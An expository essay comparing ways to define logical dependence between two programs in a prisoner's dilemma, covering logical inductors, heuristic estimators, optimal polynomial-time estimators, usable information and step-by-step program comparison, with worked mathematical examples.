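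This is the best case for calling Δ objective. Logical inductors can start with completely different prices and still agree on 0.8 in the long run. However, the theorem defines "pseudorandom" relative to each inductor's own prices. The algorithm also works with larger classes of traders, including traders with time to run A and B. The result would still be a logical inductor, since efficient traders could not exploit it either. But its price for "A_n = 1" would be close to 1 or 0 on day n, depending on A's real output. Anyone could use those prices to pick out games in which A cooperates, so the outputs would not be pseudorandom for this inductor. One of its conditional prices would then be a ratio of two numbers close to zero, and the theorem would no longer apply. Δ therefore has the same value for every logical inductor whose prices cannot be used to predict the outputs in this way.

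### A single pair on a single day

The players in the original dilemma meet only once, and the criterion guarantees nothing definite about a single game. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. Their example is a market that sets every price to zero on the 23rd day and is sensible on all other days. Traders will make a lot of money on day 23, but only a finite amount, and the criterion rules out only unlimited profit.

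Suppose that A and B play on day 23. Take any logical inductor and replace its prices on that day with one of these columns:

| Price on day 23 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A defects | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both cooperate | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| A defects and B cooperates | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Δ | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

All three versions are logical inductors. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who consults Version 1 should cooperate, and a player who consults either of the others should defect.

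A stricter test could look at one day at a time. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which proposes testing language models by betting against their stated probabilities, measures how incoherent a set of prices is on a finite list of propositions. It uses the largest profit that a trader can guarantee in every consistent world with a portfolio of at most one share in total. A market with every price at zero fails badly, because half a share of "A cooperates" and half a share of "A defects" cost nothing and are certain to pay 50 cents. But all three columns in the table pass, because each comes from a proper probability distribution over the four outcomes, so no trader can guarantee a profit. A single-day test can require credences to be coherent, but coherent credences can have any Δ from −1 to 1.

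Waiting longer does not solve the problem. If the market keeps pricing the same game between A and B, the deductive process eventually publishes both outputs, and one term of Δ loses its meaning. The useful period is some time before that, and the criterion does not specify when it begins. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that no computable rule can predict, for every theorem, how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of it. With such a rule, a program could decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible. In the long series of games, we know that Δ tends to 0.8, but the theorem does not establish whether game 1,000 or game 1,000,000 is late enough to rely on.

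A defender could treat the single game as one member of a long series, but A and B belong to many series, which may have different rates of agreement. For example, pairs of programs that share a main routine might agree 90% of the time, while pairs that estimate payoffs differently might agree 60% of the time, and A and B could belong to both groups. If infinitely many pairs belonged to both groups, and an efficient rule could pick them out, a logical inductor would learn how often those pairs agree. If A and B are the only such pair, the inductor has no frequency to learn, and the defender faces the earlier problem of deciding which other pairs resemble them.

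### What the algorithm's prices depend on

Another way to get a definite answer is to use the algorithm instead of the criterion. Once every detail is fixed, the algorithm produces one list of prices for day 23, and anyone with enough computing power can check it. But fixing the details requires choices that the theory leaves open, and those choices affect Δ.

The order of the traders determines how much wealth each one starts with. In the two-trader example, swapping the order changed the price from 0.7 to 0.5. Suppose one trader has a good method for spotting when two programs share a main routine. If it is 50th on the list, it cannot trade until day 50, and it begins with a weight of 2^(−50), less than a quadrillionth. Even if it doubled its stake every time it won, it would need 49 wins to reach the weight that the first trader started with. Until then, it hardly affects Δ. Any order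 is acceptable as long as every efficient trader appears somewhere, and the algorithm has no way to concentrate on a question that a player cares about. The prices are also partly arbitrary because the search stops at the first acceptable list of prices it finds, and on early days it would accept a wide range.

The language matters because each share is tied to a particular sentence, not to the fact it describes. Two sentences that describe A's output differently may therefore have different prices until traders close the gap. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* treats any such gap as a failure of coherence, but a logical inductor only has to close it in the long run, for pairs of sentences that an efficient program can list. The algorithm also gives a price of zero to any sentence that the merged trader ignores that day. If it ignores every sentence about A and B, both conditional prices are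 1 by convention, so Δ is 1 − 1 = 0, the same value that independence would give, even though no trader has considered whether A and B are dependent.

Finally, Δ depends on the order in which theorems arrive. Suppose that A and B always give the same output, and that one deductive process publishes this fact on day 10 and the outputs on day 1,000. Between those days, traders can profit without risk from any Δ below 1, which pushes Δ toward 1. A second process publishes the outputs on day 10 and the general fact on day 1,000. A's choice is then settled before the market has any proof that the programs match, and Δ may never come close to 1. Both processes eventually publish the same theorems, but a player choosing on day 500 would get different advice from the two markets. The player could merge the markets or go back to an earlier day's prices, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one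 market over the other.

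## The view that explicit heuristic arguments supply the measure

On this view, Δ should come directly from a list of arguments about the two programs. A logical inductor learns how often two programs agree from a long series of games, so it helps little when A and B play only once. Mathematicians often answer one-off questions by reasoning from the structure of the problem to a best guess. They need no record of similar questions, and they can write down every consideration they used. A logical inductor would give weight to such arguments only after they had succeeded.

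### Independence as a default

When someone has estimates for the probabilities of two events but knows nothing about how the events relate, the natural guess for the probability that both occur is the product of the two estimates. The Alignment Research Center calls this rule the presumption of independence. Any argument that relates the events can overturn the guess. For two programs, the rule sets Δ to zero until somebody finds a reason for a different value.

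Prime numbers show how the default can fail. Near 485 million, about one whole number in 20 is prime. For a random number x of about that size, the default probability that x and x + 1 are both prime is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1/400. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the true probability is zero. The conditional difference is about −0.05, while the default gives 0. The default also predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many such pairs exist. An estimate of this kind allows for chance, but not for the possibility that the independence assumption is wrong.

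For x and x + 2, the default needs only a correction. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. A prime x above 3 is not a multiple of 3, so x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time, compared with a third of the time for a random number. Larger primes lower the chance in the same way, but by less.

| Relationships noticed | Chance that x + 2 is prime, given that x is | Conditional difference |
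|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0 |
| Both numbers are odd | 10% | 0.053 |
| The effect of dividing by 3 | 7.5% | 0.026 |
| All known effects | 6.6% | 0.017 |

The last row fits the available counts of primes, and it implies that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Mathematicians have proved much less. In September 2026, Mackenzie (2026) still described this "twin prime" claim as a conjecture in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*. That month theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that an AI company had lowered the proved bound on prime gaps to 186, meaning that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. Proofs are harder because they have to rule out every relationship that could change the answer, while an estimate uses only the relationships that people have found.

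### What a heuristic estimator would do

A heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that turns arguments of this kind into a best guess. It would always output a number, even when given no arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict without a valid proof.

Write E(X | π) for the estimate of X given the arguments π. If each program scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, E(A | π) is the credence that A cooperates. The Alignment Research Center wants an estimator to have six properties:

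- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone who can prove that X is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- Adding an irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
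- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The rules about irrelevant arguments and independence are still informal because they rely on an intuitive sense of what is relevant. But even the more basic rules exclude some simple methods, such as taking the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. If nobody has proved anything about A and B, this method gives each of the four pairs of outputs a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one pair must occur.

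Dependence now has a definition relative to a list of arguments. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, call the following quantity the subjective covariance of A and B:

E(AB | π) − E(A | π)E(B | π)

The estimated covariance is zero until an argument relates the two programs. Dividing it by the variance of A's output gives Δ, as before. Like a compute budget, the list of arguments determines how much the estimator takes into account. If the list includes a proof of what A outputs, the variance is zero and Δ is undefined, as it was for the unlimited reasoner.

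### A circuit with a shared part

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the default with a small circuit that has three input bits, z1, z2 and z3. The circuit's last gate outputs 1 when two AND gates give different outputs. These two gates reproduce all the values in the example:

A = (z1 XOR z3) AND (z1 OR z2)

B = (z1 XOR z3) AND (z2 OR z3)

XOR gives 1 when its inputs differ, and OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. A and B share one component and differ in another, like the two players in the prisoner's dilemma.

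If every input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the XOR gate outputs 1 half the time and each OR gate three quarters of the time. A and B therefore each output 1 with probability 3/8. If they were independent, the probability that they differ would be 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8, or 30/64. In fact they differ for only two of the eight inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the true probability is 2/8, or 16/64.

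The next table adds the missing relationships one at a time and presumes independence for everything else.

| Relationships noticed | Both output 1 | Outputs differ | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9/64 | 30/64 | 0 |
| A and B share the XOR gate | 18/64 | 12/64 | 0.60 |
| The OR gates share the input z2 | 20/64 | 8/64 | 0.73 |
| When XOR gives 1, exactly one of z1 and z3 is 1 | 16/64 | 16/64 | 0.47 |

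In the last row, an XOR output of 1 guarantees that one OR gate gives 1 and leaves the other equal to z2. So B outputs 1 with probability 2/3 if A outputs 1, and with probability 1/5 if A outputs 0. Δ is 2/3 − 1/5 = 7/15, and the covariance is 7/64. Noticing the shared XOR gate is not enough to find the right value, because the two OR gates depend on the same inputs as the XOR gate.

The inputs do not have to be random. These estimators can assign an unknown input bit a probability of 1/2, and they would do the same for a fixed bit that was too hard to compute and showed no sign of bias. So z1, z2 and z3 could record whether three very distant digits of π are odd. A and B would then each have a single fixed output, and Δ would still be 7/15.

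### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Christiano and colleagues add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, the estimate for each of the 20 digits is 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate of the sum to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. With all 20 proofs, the estimate is 78, which is the correct sum. If the estimator could have predicted this fall from the start, its first estimate should have been lower.

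They express this idea in two rules. Iterated estimation concerns a small set of arguments Π′ contained in a larger set Π:

E(E(Y | Π) | Π′) = E(Y | Π′)

In words, the estimator's best guess about what it would estimate with more arguments is its present estimate.

Error orthogonality extends the principle to pairs of quantities. Let Π₁ and Π₂ be any two sets of arguments contained in Π. The rule is

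E((Y − E(Y | Π)) × E(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Let X be A's output and Y be B's. If the estimate of Y were, by the estimator's own assessment, too low whenever the estimate of X was high, adding a multiple of the estimate of X would improve it. Error orthogonality rules this out, so the estimate of Y must already include everything that, by the same assessment, the estimate of X indicates about Y. Without this condition, some of the dependence between the programs could remain in the errors.

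Neither rule makes Δ itself stable. Suppose the inputs to the circuit are digits of π and someone proves the value of z2. If z2 is 1, A and B both equal the XOR gate, so Δ rises from 7/15 to 1. If z2 is 0, A and B can never both output 1, and Δ falls to −1/3. If outputting 1 means cooperating, then with b = 3 and c = 1, the proof leads to cooperation when z2 is 1 and defection when z2 is 0.

After the proof, the covariance is either 16/64 or −4/64, which averages to 6/64, compared with 7/64 before. The remaining 1/64 is the covariance between the two new estimates, since learning z2 moves the estimates for A and B either both to 1/2 or both to 1/4. An estimator can therefore obey iterated estimation even if its estimate of the covariance shrinks on average as more arguments arrive.

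The two rules are also hard to use in the search for an estimator. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing expressions of that form and returning the required answer as a special case. Both rules concern the estimator's predictions of its own outputs, which are hard to work with before the estimator exists.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an external test, which requires an estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors across a chosen distribution of problems. They found problems with the test in both of their case studies. For products of jointly normal variables, they proved that computing a linear estimator that passes is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. For the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries, an estimator that passed sometimes gave negative answers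 for matrices of positive numbers. They concluded that the external test was unlikely to succeed. Applying it to A and B would also require choosing a distribution of similar pairs, which explicit arguments were supposed to avoid.

### Which estimators exist

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center knew of no estimator with all six properties. Its best attempt was cumulant propagation, which works through a circuit of additions and multiplications one gate at a time. At each gate it estimates the mean of the result, its covariances with other values, and the higher-order versions of covariance, called cumulants. An argument is a list of the cumulants to track, and the method sets all others to zero. To argue that two parts of a circuit are dependent, someone adds that pair to the list.

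Cumulant propagation fails to respect proofs, and a case with three programs shows why this matters. Each program scores +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, and is equally likely to do either. A agrees with B 95% of the time, and B agrees with C 95% of the time, so both covariances are 0.9. If nobody has listed the pair A and C, the method sets their covariance to zero, as if they agreed only half the time. But A and C must agree at least 90% of the time. This zero makes the estimate of (A − 2B + C)² equal to −1.2, although no square can be negative.

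A better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which treats B's disagreements with A as independent of its disagreements with C. So a Δ of zero isn't always justified when there is no direct argument about two programs. The Alignment Research Center can repair missing covariances in this way, but it knew of no repair for higher-order cumulants that avoided an exponential increase in computing time.

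Recent work has aimed at narrower problems. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that has guided the center's research for about a year. Sampling estimates a program's average output by running it on random inputs. The conjecture is that, for any type of program, some estimator can do at least as well by analyzing the program's description, without ever assuming that unexamined inputs behave like the examined ones.

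The most detailed result so far concerns neural networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) use cumulant propagation to estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs. They start with the known cumulants of the inputs and update them layer by layer. For networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, they prove that the method can reach a small target error with less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width.

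In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error under 30%. A similar ability would help in estimating Δ, because one of its two terms depends entirely on a case that may be very unlikely. The Alignment Research Center also reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on problems it can write as expectations of random products.

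These estimators already calculate covariances between parts of a network when estimating its average output. But Wu and colleagues tested the averages, not the dependence between two separately written programs. Their guarantees cover only random weights, and trained networks remain an open problem. Like trained networks, A and B have non-random structure, because a programmer designed them, and an estimator would need arguments that describe that structure. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, the Alignment Research Center admits that it does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use such structure.

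### Whether different lists lead to the same number

Anyone who uses the same estimator and the same list of arguments will get the same Δ, so disagreements are easier to resolve than they are between two private credences. Suppose one player has noticed only the shared XOR gate and gets a Δ of 0.60 for the circuit, while another has noticed everything in the table and gets 0.47. If they combine their lists, both will get 0.47, because order and repetition make no difference.

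Players who use different estimators may still disagree after sharing all their arguments. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, the Alignment Research Center explains subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. The Center gives two computer science conjectures, P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP, as an example of a positive subjective correlation, and accepts that reasonable people can disagree about its size. Good reasoners may share a core of heuristics, but no one has written that core down as a complete estimator.

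Adding a valid argument can make an estimate worse. In the circuit, noticing that the OR gates share an input moved Δ from 0.60 to 0.73, further from 7/15. The same thing happens in the Alignment Research Center's estimate of the probability that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Checking one small case and allowing for solutions that are multiples of smaller ones lowers the estimate from 2.8% to 1.4%. Correcting for the uneven spacing of fourth powers then raises it to 1.7%, and correcting for their remainders after division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. The equation has no solutions, so the last two corrections made the estimate worse.

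Someone can mislead the estimator by choosing which arguments to present. Suppose that A and B play 1,000 fixed games and agree in exactly 500. Score each agreement +1 and each disagreement −1, so the true total is 0. An estimator with no reason to expect either result also starts at 0. An advocate who presents only proofs of 300 agreements raises the estimate to 300. Every proof is correct, but the estimator makes no allowance for how the advocate chose them.

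Letting an opponent reply would help here, but not always. The Alignment Research Center considers an infinite sum in which each term is a weight multiplied by 2, for a third of the terms, or by −1, for the rest. The weights shrink steadily. Two debaters take turns revealing one term each. The debater arguing for a high total has larger terms to reveal, so the estimate grows without limit even though the sum is finite. In another example, selected arguments can push an estimate back and forth forever between values close to −1 and 1, even though everyone can prove that the answer lies between −1 and 1.

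These failures seem to be confined to badly behaved quantities. For other quantities, the Alignment Research Center hopes that after a good argument, further arguments, even misleading ones, cannot move the estimate far. The evidence is mostly historical. When a pattern in mathematics departs from a simple heuristic estimate, mathematicians have usually found a reason for the departure.

Some presumptions have also held up well. *A Mike's-Eye View* treats whether each number has an even or odd number of prime factors as an independent coin toss. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the Riemann hypothesis has now been proved with the help of AI. It implies that the even and odd cases balance almost as closely as coin tosses would. But no one has proved that heuristic estimates settle in general, or that a suitable estimator exists.

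Even if they do settle, Δ needs an extra condition. For the circuit with random inputs, 7/15 is the final value, because no argument can reveal inputs that are still random. If the inputs are digits of π, a complete list of relevant arguments includes a calculation of those digits, which leaves Δ undefined. A supporter of this view must therefore admit arguments about how the programs work but exclude arguments that compute their outputs. This is easy for the circuit, whose gates and inputs are separate, but much harder for two players who read each other's source code, since running part of the shared routine both shows how it works and reveals some of its results.

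One way to decide which arguments to include would be to score them, giving credit for what they explain and subtracting a penalty for length. A long step-by-step calculation would then score badly. The Alignment Research Center suggests a simple formula of this kind but considers it too crude, because it counts every step of an argument as equally surprising. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives an intuitive argument that a score with the right trade-offs should exist. Until someone finds one, Δ is the same only for reasoners who use the same estimator and the same list of arguments.

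## The view that a class of efficient algorithms fixes the measure

A player, a market and an estimator with a list of arguments are each one reasoner among many. Another approach is to consider all efficient algorithms for predicting the outputs and take Δ from the most accurate. If the most accurate algorithms all give nearly the same credences, nobody has to choose between reasoners. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) developed the theory behind this view, which offers the best prospect so far of an objective Δ.

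### A bet on a license plate

Kosoy begins with two friends who see a car with the license plate 7614829. One of them claims that the number is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers, and offers odds of 10 to 1. The other knows that this is a guess, but can't do the full calculation either. Some quick arithmetic still helps. About 6% of whole numbers of this size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and it is not a multiple of 3 or 5, which raises the chance by factors of 3/2 and 5/4:

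0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 22%

At 10 to 1, betting on "prime" is worthwhile if the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%. The second friend takes the bet and loses, because 7,614,829 equals 271 × 28,099.

The loss does not show that 22% was a bad credence. Zero would have been more accurate, but neither friend had time to find that out. Applying the same method to many plates would be a fairer test. With more time, the second friend could try more divisors, and the credence would eventually reach 0 or 1.

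Kosoy points out that the example is only informal, because an efficient algorithm can test whether a number is prime. The winner of a competition among all efficient algorithms would be certain about every plate. To get a figure like 22%, we would have to restrict the competition to a weaker class of algorithms.

### How the competition works

In Kosoy's theory, each question concerns an instance, x, drawn at random from a specified distribution. For two programs, x could be the input that describes the game, and the question could be whether A cooperates on it. A number k sets the difficulty, usually through the length of x. Write f(x) for the true answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. An algorithm P that runs in polynomial time is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time algorithm Q,

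average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power.

Squared error encourages accurate probabilities. If the answer is yes 30% of the time and an algorithm can find no further pattern, its best output is 0.3, which has an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an output of 0.5.

The winner's mistakes contain no pattern that an efficient algorithm could exploit, since correcting for such a pattern would reduce the error. So the average of (P(x) − f(x)) × S(x) must be close to zero for every efficient algorithm S with bounded outputs. This resembles the error orthogonality rule for heuristic estimators, except that the average uses the true answers rather than the estimator's own estimates of its errors.

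Several familiar properties of probability follow. Estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up to an estimate that either event occurs. The estimates are also well calibrated if the competing algorithms may use enough advice, which is extra data that depends on k but not on x. If the instances on which P outputs a number between 0.7 and 0.8 make up a share α of the distribution, the proportion of them with the answer yes lies between 0.7 − √(ε/α) and 0.8 + √(ε/α). For example, if ε is one in a million and α is 1%, the proportion is between 0.69 and 0.81.

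### Conditional estimates

There are two natural ways to get the conditional credences in Δ. One is to divide the estimate that both programs cooperate by the estimate that A cooperates, as with credences and prices. The other is to hold a new competition using only instances on which A cooperates, so that algorithms predicting B's output can take A's cooperation for granted. Kosoy proves that dividing optimal estimates produces a winner of the new competition. Conversely, multiplying a winner of the new competition by the estimate that A cooperates gives an optimal estimate that both cooperate. The allowance for error grows as the condition becomes rarer, so the result guarantees little about actions that A almost never takes.

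On any particular instance A takes only one of the two actions, so one term of Δ has a false condition. Suppose that A cooperates on x. The term for defection then comes from an estimator chosen for its accuracy on the instances where A defects. Kosoy proves that this estimator's output on x is usually not arbitrary, provided that A's output is hard to predict. Two estimators that are both optimal on the instances where A defects nearly agree on those instances. If they disagreed much more on the instances where A cooperates, an efficient algorithm could use their disagreement to predict A's output. The theorem therefore requires that the estimated chance of defection never falls below a fixed fraction of its overall frequency.

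### Two programs that depend on a hidden string

Cryptography provides cases in which we can calculate Δ exactly. A one-way function g is easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm recovers a random string x from g(x) more than a negligible fraction of the time. Assume g is one-way and never gives two strings the same output. Two strings x and y are chosen at random, and both players receive g(x) and y. The string y selects some of the bits of x, and the hidden bit is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1.

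The players are slow programs that try every possible string until they find x. An efficient estimator is given g(x) and y but can't run this search in the time it has. By the Goldreich–Levin theorem, it cannot guess the hidden bit correctly noticeably more than half the time.

Kosoy uses this theorem to show that the constant 1/2, whose squared error is always 1/4, is an optimal estimate of the bit. Suppose another estimator had an average squared error of 0.24. An algorithm that guesses "1" with whatever probability the estimator outputs would be wrong at most √0.24, or about 49%, of the time, which the theorem rules out.

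Now add a third random string, z, which selects a second hidden bit from the same x. The players can use the two bits in different ways:

| A cooperates if | B cooperates if | Both cooperate | p | q | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first bit is 1 | the first bit is 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the first bit is 1 | both bits are 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| the first bit is 1 | the second bit is 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

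Let u and v be the two bits, and let w be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Then uv = (u + v − w)/2. The bit w is also a hidden bit of x, selected by the string that has a 1 wherever y and z differ, so the estimates of u, v and w are all 1/2. The estimate of uv, which is the chance that both bits are 1, is therefore (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2)/2, or 1/4.

Kosoy also gives a more general rule for multiplying estimates, as one would for independent events. It applies when A's output depends on only part of the instance, and an efficient algorithm given that part can randomly generate the rest together with B's output. Suppose A's bit comes from x and B's from a separate string x′. An efficient algorithm can pick a random x′ and compute g(x′) and B's bit, so learning B's real output adds no information about A's. The estimate that both cooperate is again 1/4, and Δ is 0. The rule does not cover two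 bits of the same x, because generating the second bit would require finding x.

The view needs values like these. Once someone has chosen the strings, both outputs are fixed, yet Δ can be 1, 1/2 or 0, and all optimal estimators give nearly the same value. The logical inductor's Δ also stabilized when outputs were pseudorandom, but only relative to that inductor's own prices, whereas here no efficient algorithm can predict the hidden bits.

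### When a best algorithm exists

If algorithms may use advice, every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator, under a looser standard than "negligible" for ignoring errors. For each level of difficulty and each time limit, the advice is the most accurate program below a certain length. But there may be no way to compute this advice, in which case Δ has a definite value that nobody can find. The looser standard also affects the answer, because an output counts as known under that standard if an algorithm can compute it in slightly more than polynomial time.

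An estimator can do without the advice when an efficient program can generate random instances together with their answers. Kosoy compares this to an exam, where the examiner knows the answers although the student can't easily find them. The one-way function allows this because the examiner can choose x first and then compute g(x) and the hidden bits. The estimator tests programs on practice questions and uses the one that does best. With a time limit of 1,022 steps per run, it tries all 2,047 programs of up to 10 bits on 10,000 practice questions. It tries longer programs only at much higher time limits, about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for a program of 100 bits.

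Two ordinary slow programs may have no hidden string that makes practice questions easy to write. Running them might be the only way to learn what they do in a random game.

The theory also gives no useful Δ for the long series of games in which the logical inductor did best. That series had exactly one game for each n, so if n is the level of difficulty, two bits of advice can store both players' outputs. With that advice, the best estimator is always right, and Δ is undefined. Removing the advice does not help. Kosoy proves that an estimator that is optimal without advice must also do as well as estimators that use a fixed amount of it. An optimal estimator for this series therefore exists only if an efficient algorithm can already predict the outputs almost perfectly. Δ can be informative only if there are many possible games at each level of difficulty.

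### Information for limited observers

A related approach measures dependence in bits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a family V of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y, and its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Write H(Y) for the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve without seeing X, and H(Y | X) for the lowest when the method sees X. The predictive V-information from X to Y is

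I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

V must include methods that ignore X, so the information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, the information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure.

Mutual information is the same in both directions, and processing X cannot increase what it reveals about Y. V-information lacks both properties. If V contains all efficient methods, x provides full information about g(x), but g(x) provides very little usable information about x. Processing can also create usable information, as decryption does. An observer who can read but cannot break codes learns almost nothing about a message's topic from the encrypted version, but can easily identify the topic once someone decrypts it. An observer with unlimited computing power could have worked everything out from the encrypted version.

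Applying this idea to A and B means comparing the best prediction of B's output from the instance alone with the best prediction when A's output is also available. In the table's three cases, A's output provides 1 bit, 0.31 bits and 0 bits of information about B's. B's output provides the same amount about A's, because an efficient algorithm with good probability estimates for the four pairs of outputs can condition on either player's output by dividing. Asymmetry requires longer outputs, which can take a lot of computation to interpret.

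Xu and colleagues prove that observers can estimate V-information from random samples if V is not too complex, with an error that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Two observers who agree on V and on the distribution can therefore check each other's results. But V-information cannot replace Δ in the condition bΔ > c, because programs that always do the opposite of each other also share 1 bit.

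In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add the length of the prediction program to its average penalty. Their time-limited observer chooses the program with the smallest total. The length of that program, called epiplexity, measures the structure that the observer can learn. Its average penalty, called time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer. Suppose that a cryptographic generator stretches k random bits into a much longer string of n bits. The Shannon entropy of the string is only k, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers the time-bounded entropy is almost n, while the epiplexity stays close to a constant. Such observers can treat the generator's output as pure noise, much as the optimal estimator treats a hidden bit as a coin toss.

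### Which games to count

All of these measures require a distribution over instances because, as Kosoy notes, an estimator's accuracy depends on how likely each question is to come up. Suppose the friend had taken 7614829 from a list that was half primes and half products of two primes above 100. Every number on this list passes the checks for 2, 3 and 5, so the best quick estimate would be 50% instead of 22%, even though the number and the arithmetic are the same.

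Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A single case belongs to many groups, and its probability can depend on which group is used. The game between A and B could equally be a random draw from all the payoffs these two programs might face, from all the pairs a programmer might make by rewriting one part of a program, or from all pairs of programs below a certain length. The view therefore replaces the problem of choosing a reasoner with the problem of choosing a distribution.

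Kosoy proves that an optimal estimator remains optimal when certain instances get more weight, if an efficient algorithm can calculate the weights and the favored instances were not too rare originally. An estimator that is optimal for a broad range of pairs is therefore also optimal for pairs that share a main routine, as long as an efficient algorithm can recognize them and they are common enough. A defender of this view can recommend a broad distribution and rely on the estimator to distinguish the relevant groups. This partly answers the objection that A and B belong to several series with different rates of agreement.

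The defense fails when the weights depend on something that efficient algorithms cannot compute. In the earlier case, A uses the first hidden bit and B uses the second. Suppose one host chooses all three strings at random, while another knows x and chooses the strings so that the two hidden bits match 90% of the time. Both hosts can produce exactly the same game, but the optimal estimators for the first host give a Δ of 0, while those for the second give 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player should defect if the game came from the first host and cooperate if it came from the second. An efficient player cannot determine from the game itself which host produced it, and so cannot determine which Δ to use.

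### A single instance

Even a fixed distribution does not determine Δ for a single game. Kosoy proves that two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average if the length of the instances grows no faster than some power of k, but they can still differ greatly on individual instances. If x and y each have 100 bits, there are 2²⁰⁰ equally likely instances, and changing an estimate on one of them adds at most 2⁻²⁰⁰ to the average squared error. An estimator could give a Δ of 1 on every instance except one, give −1 on that one, and still be optimal. The credences of logical inductors are similarly unconstrained on any single day.

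The requirement also applies only in the limit of large k, because an algorithm can store the correct answers to any finite number of questions. For one pair of programs on one input, the most accurate algorithm prints the correct pair of outputs from storage. It is very efficient, but its credences are all 0 or 1, so Δ is undefined, as it was for the unlimited reasoner.

Counting program length against a program, as Finzi and colleagues do, makes this trick less attractive but does not give a definite answer. Storing A's output makes the program about one bit longer and saves one bit of penalty compared with a credence of 1/2, so which program scores better depends on details of the programming language.

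## The view that dependence lies in the programs themselves

All the measures so far rely on a reasoner who does not know the outputs. Once the reasoner works them out, Δ is undefined, although nothing about A and B has changed. Some theorists therefore look for dependence in the code and the steps the programs take when they run. On this view, two programs are related or unrelated regardless of who is reasoning about them, just as two cars either have the same model of engine or do not.

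### The same output for different reasons

Suppose A cooperates because its main routine has worked out the payoffs. Another program, C, counts the letters in the rules of the game and cooperates if the total is even. The total happens to be even, so A and C both cooperate. Correcting a spelling mistake in the rules could make C defect, while A would still cooperate.

In *Logical Correlation*, the blogger niplav considers an opponent like C, which gives the same outputs as the player for completely different "reasons", so the player has little control over it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make a similar distinction using calculators. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 both show 7,336, even on opposite sides of the universe, because they compute the same function. A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo might also both happen to be pink, but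 if the buyer in Paris had chosen green, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink.

A bounded reasoner who had read both listings but not counted the letters would also treat C's output as unrelated to A's. The two sides agree that the dependence is zero in this case, but disagree about whether this is because the reasoner is ignorant or because the programs share no process.

### Comparing programs step by step

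niplav proposes a formula for programs on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes 0s and 1s on a tape, one cell at a time. It compares the final tapes first, and then the tapes at each earlier step, working backward:

distance = d(final tapes) + 1 − exp(−S)

S = γ × d(tapes one step before the end) + γ² × d(tapes two steps before the end) + …

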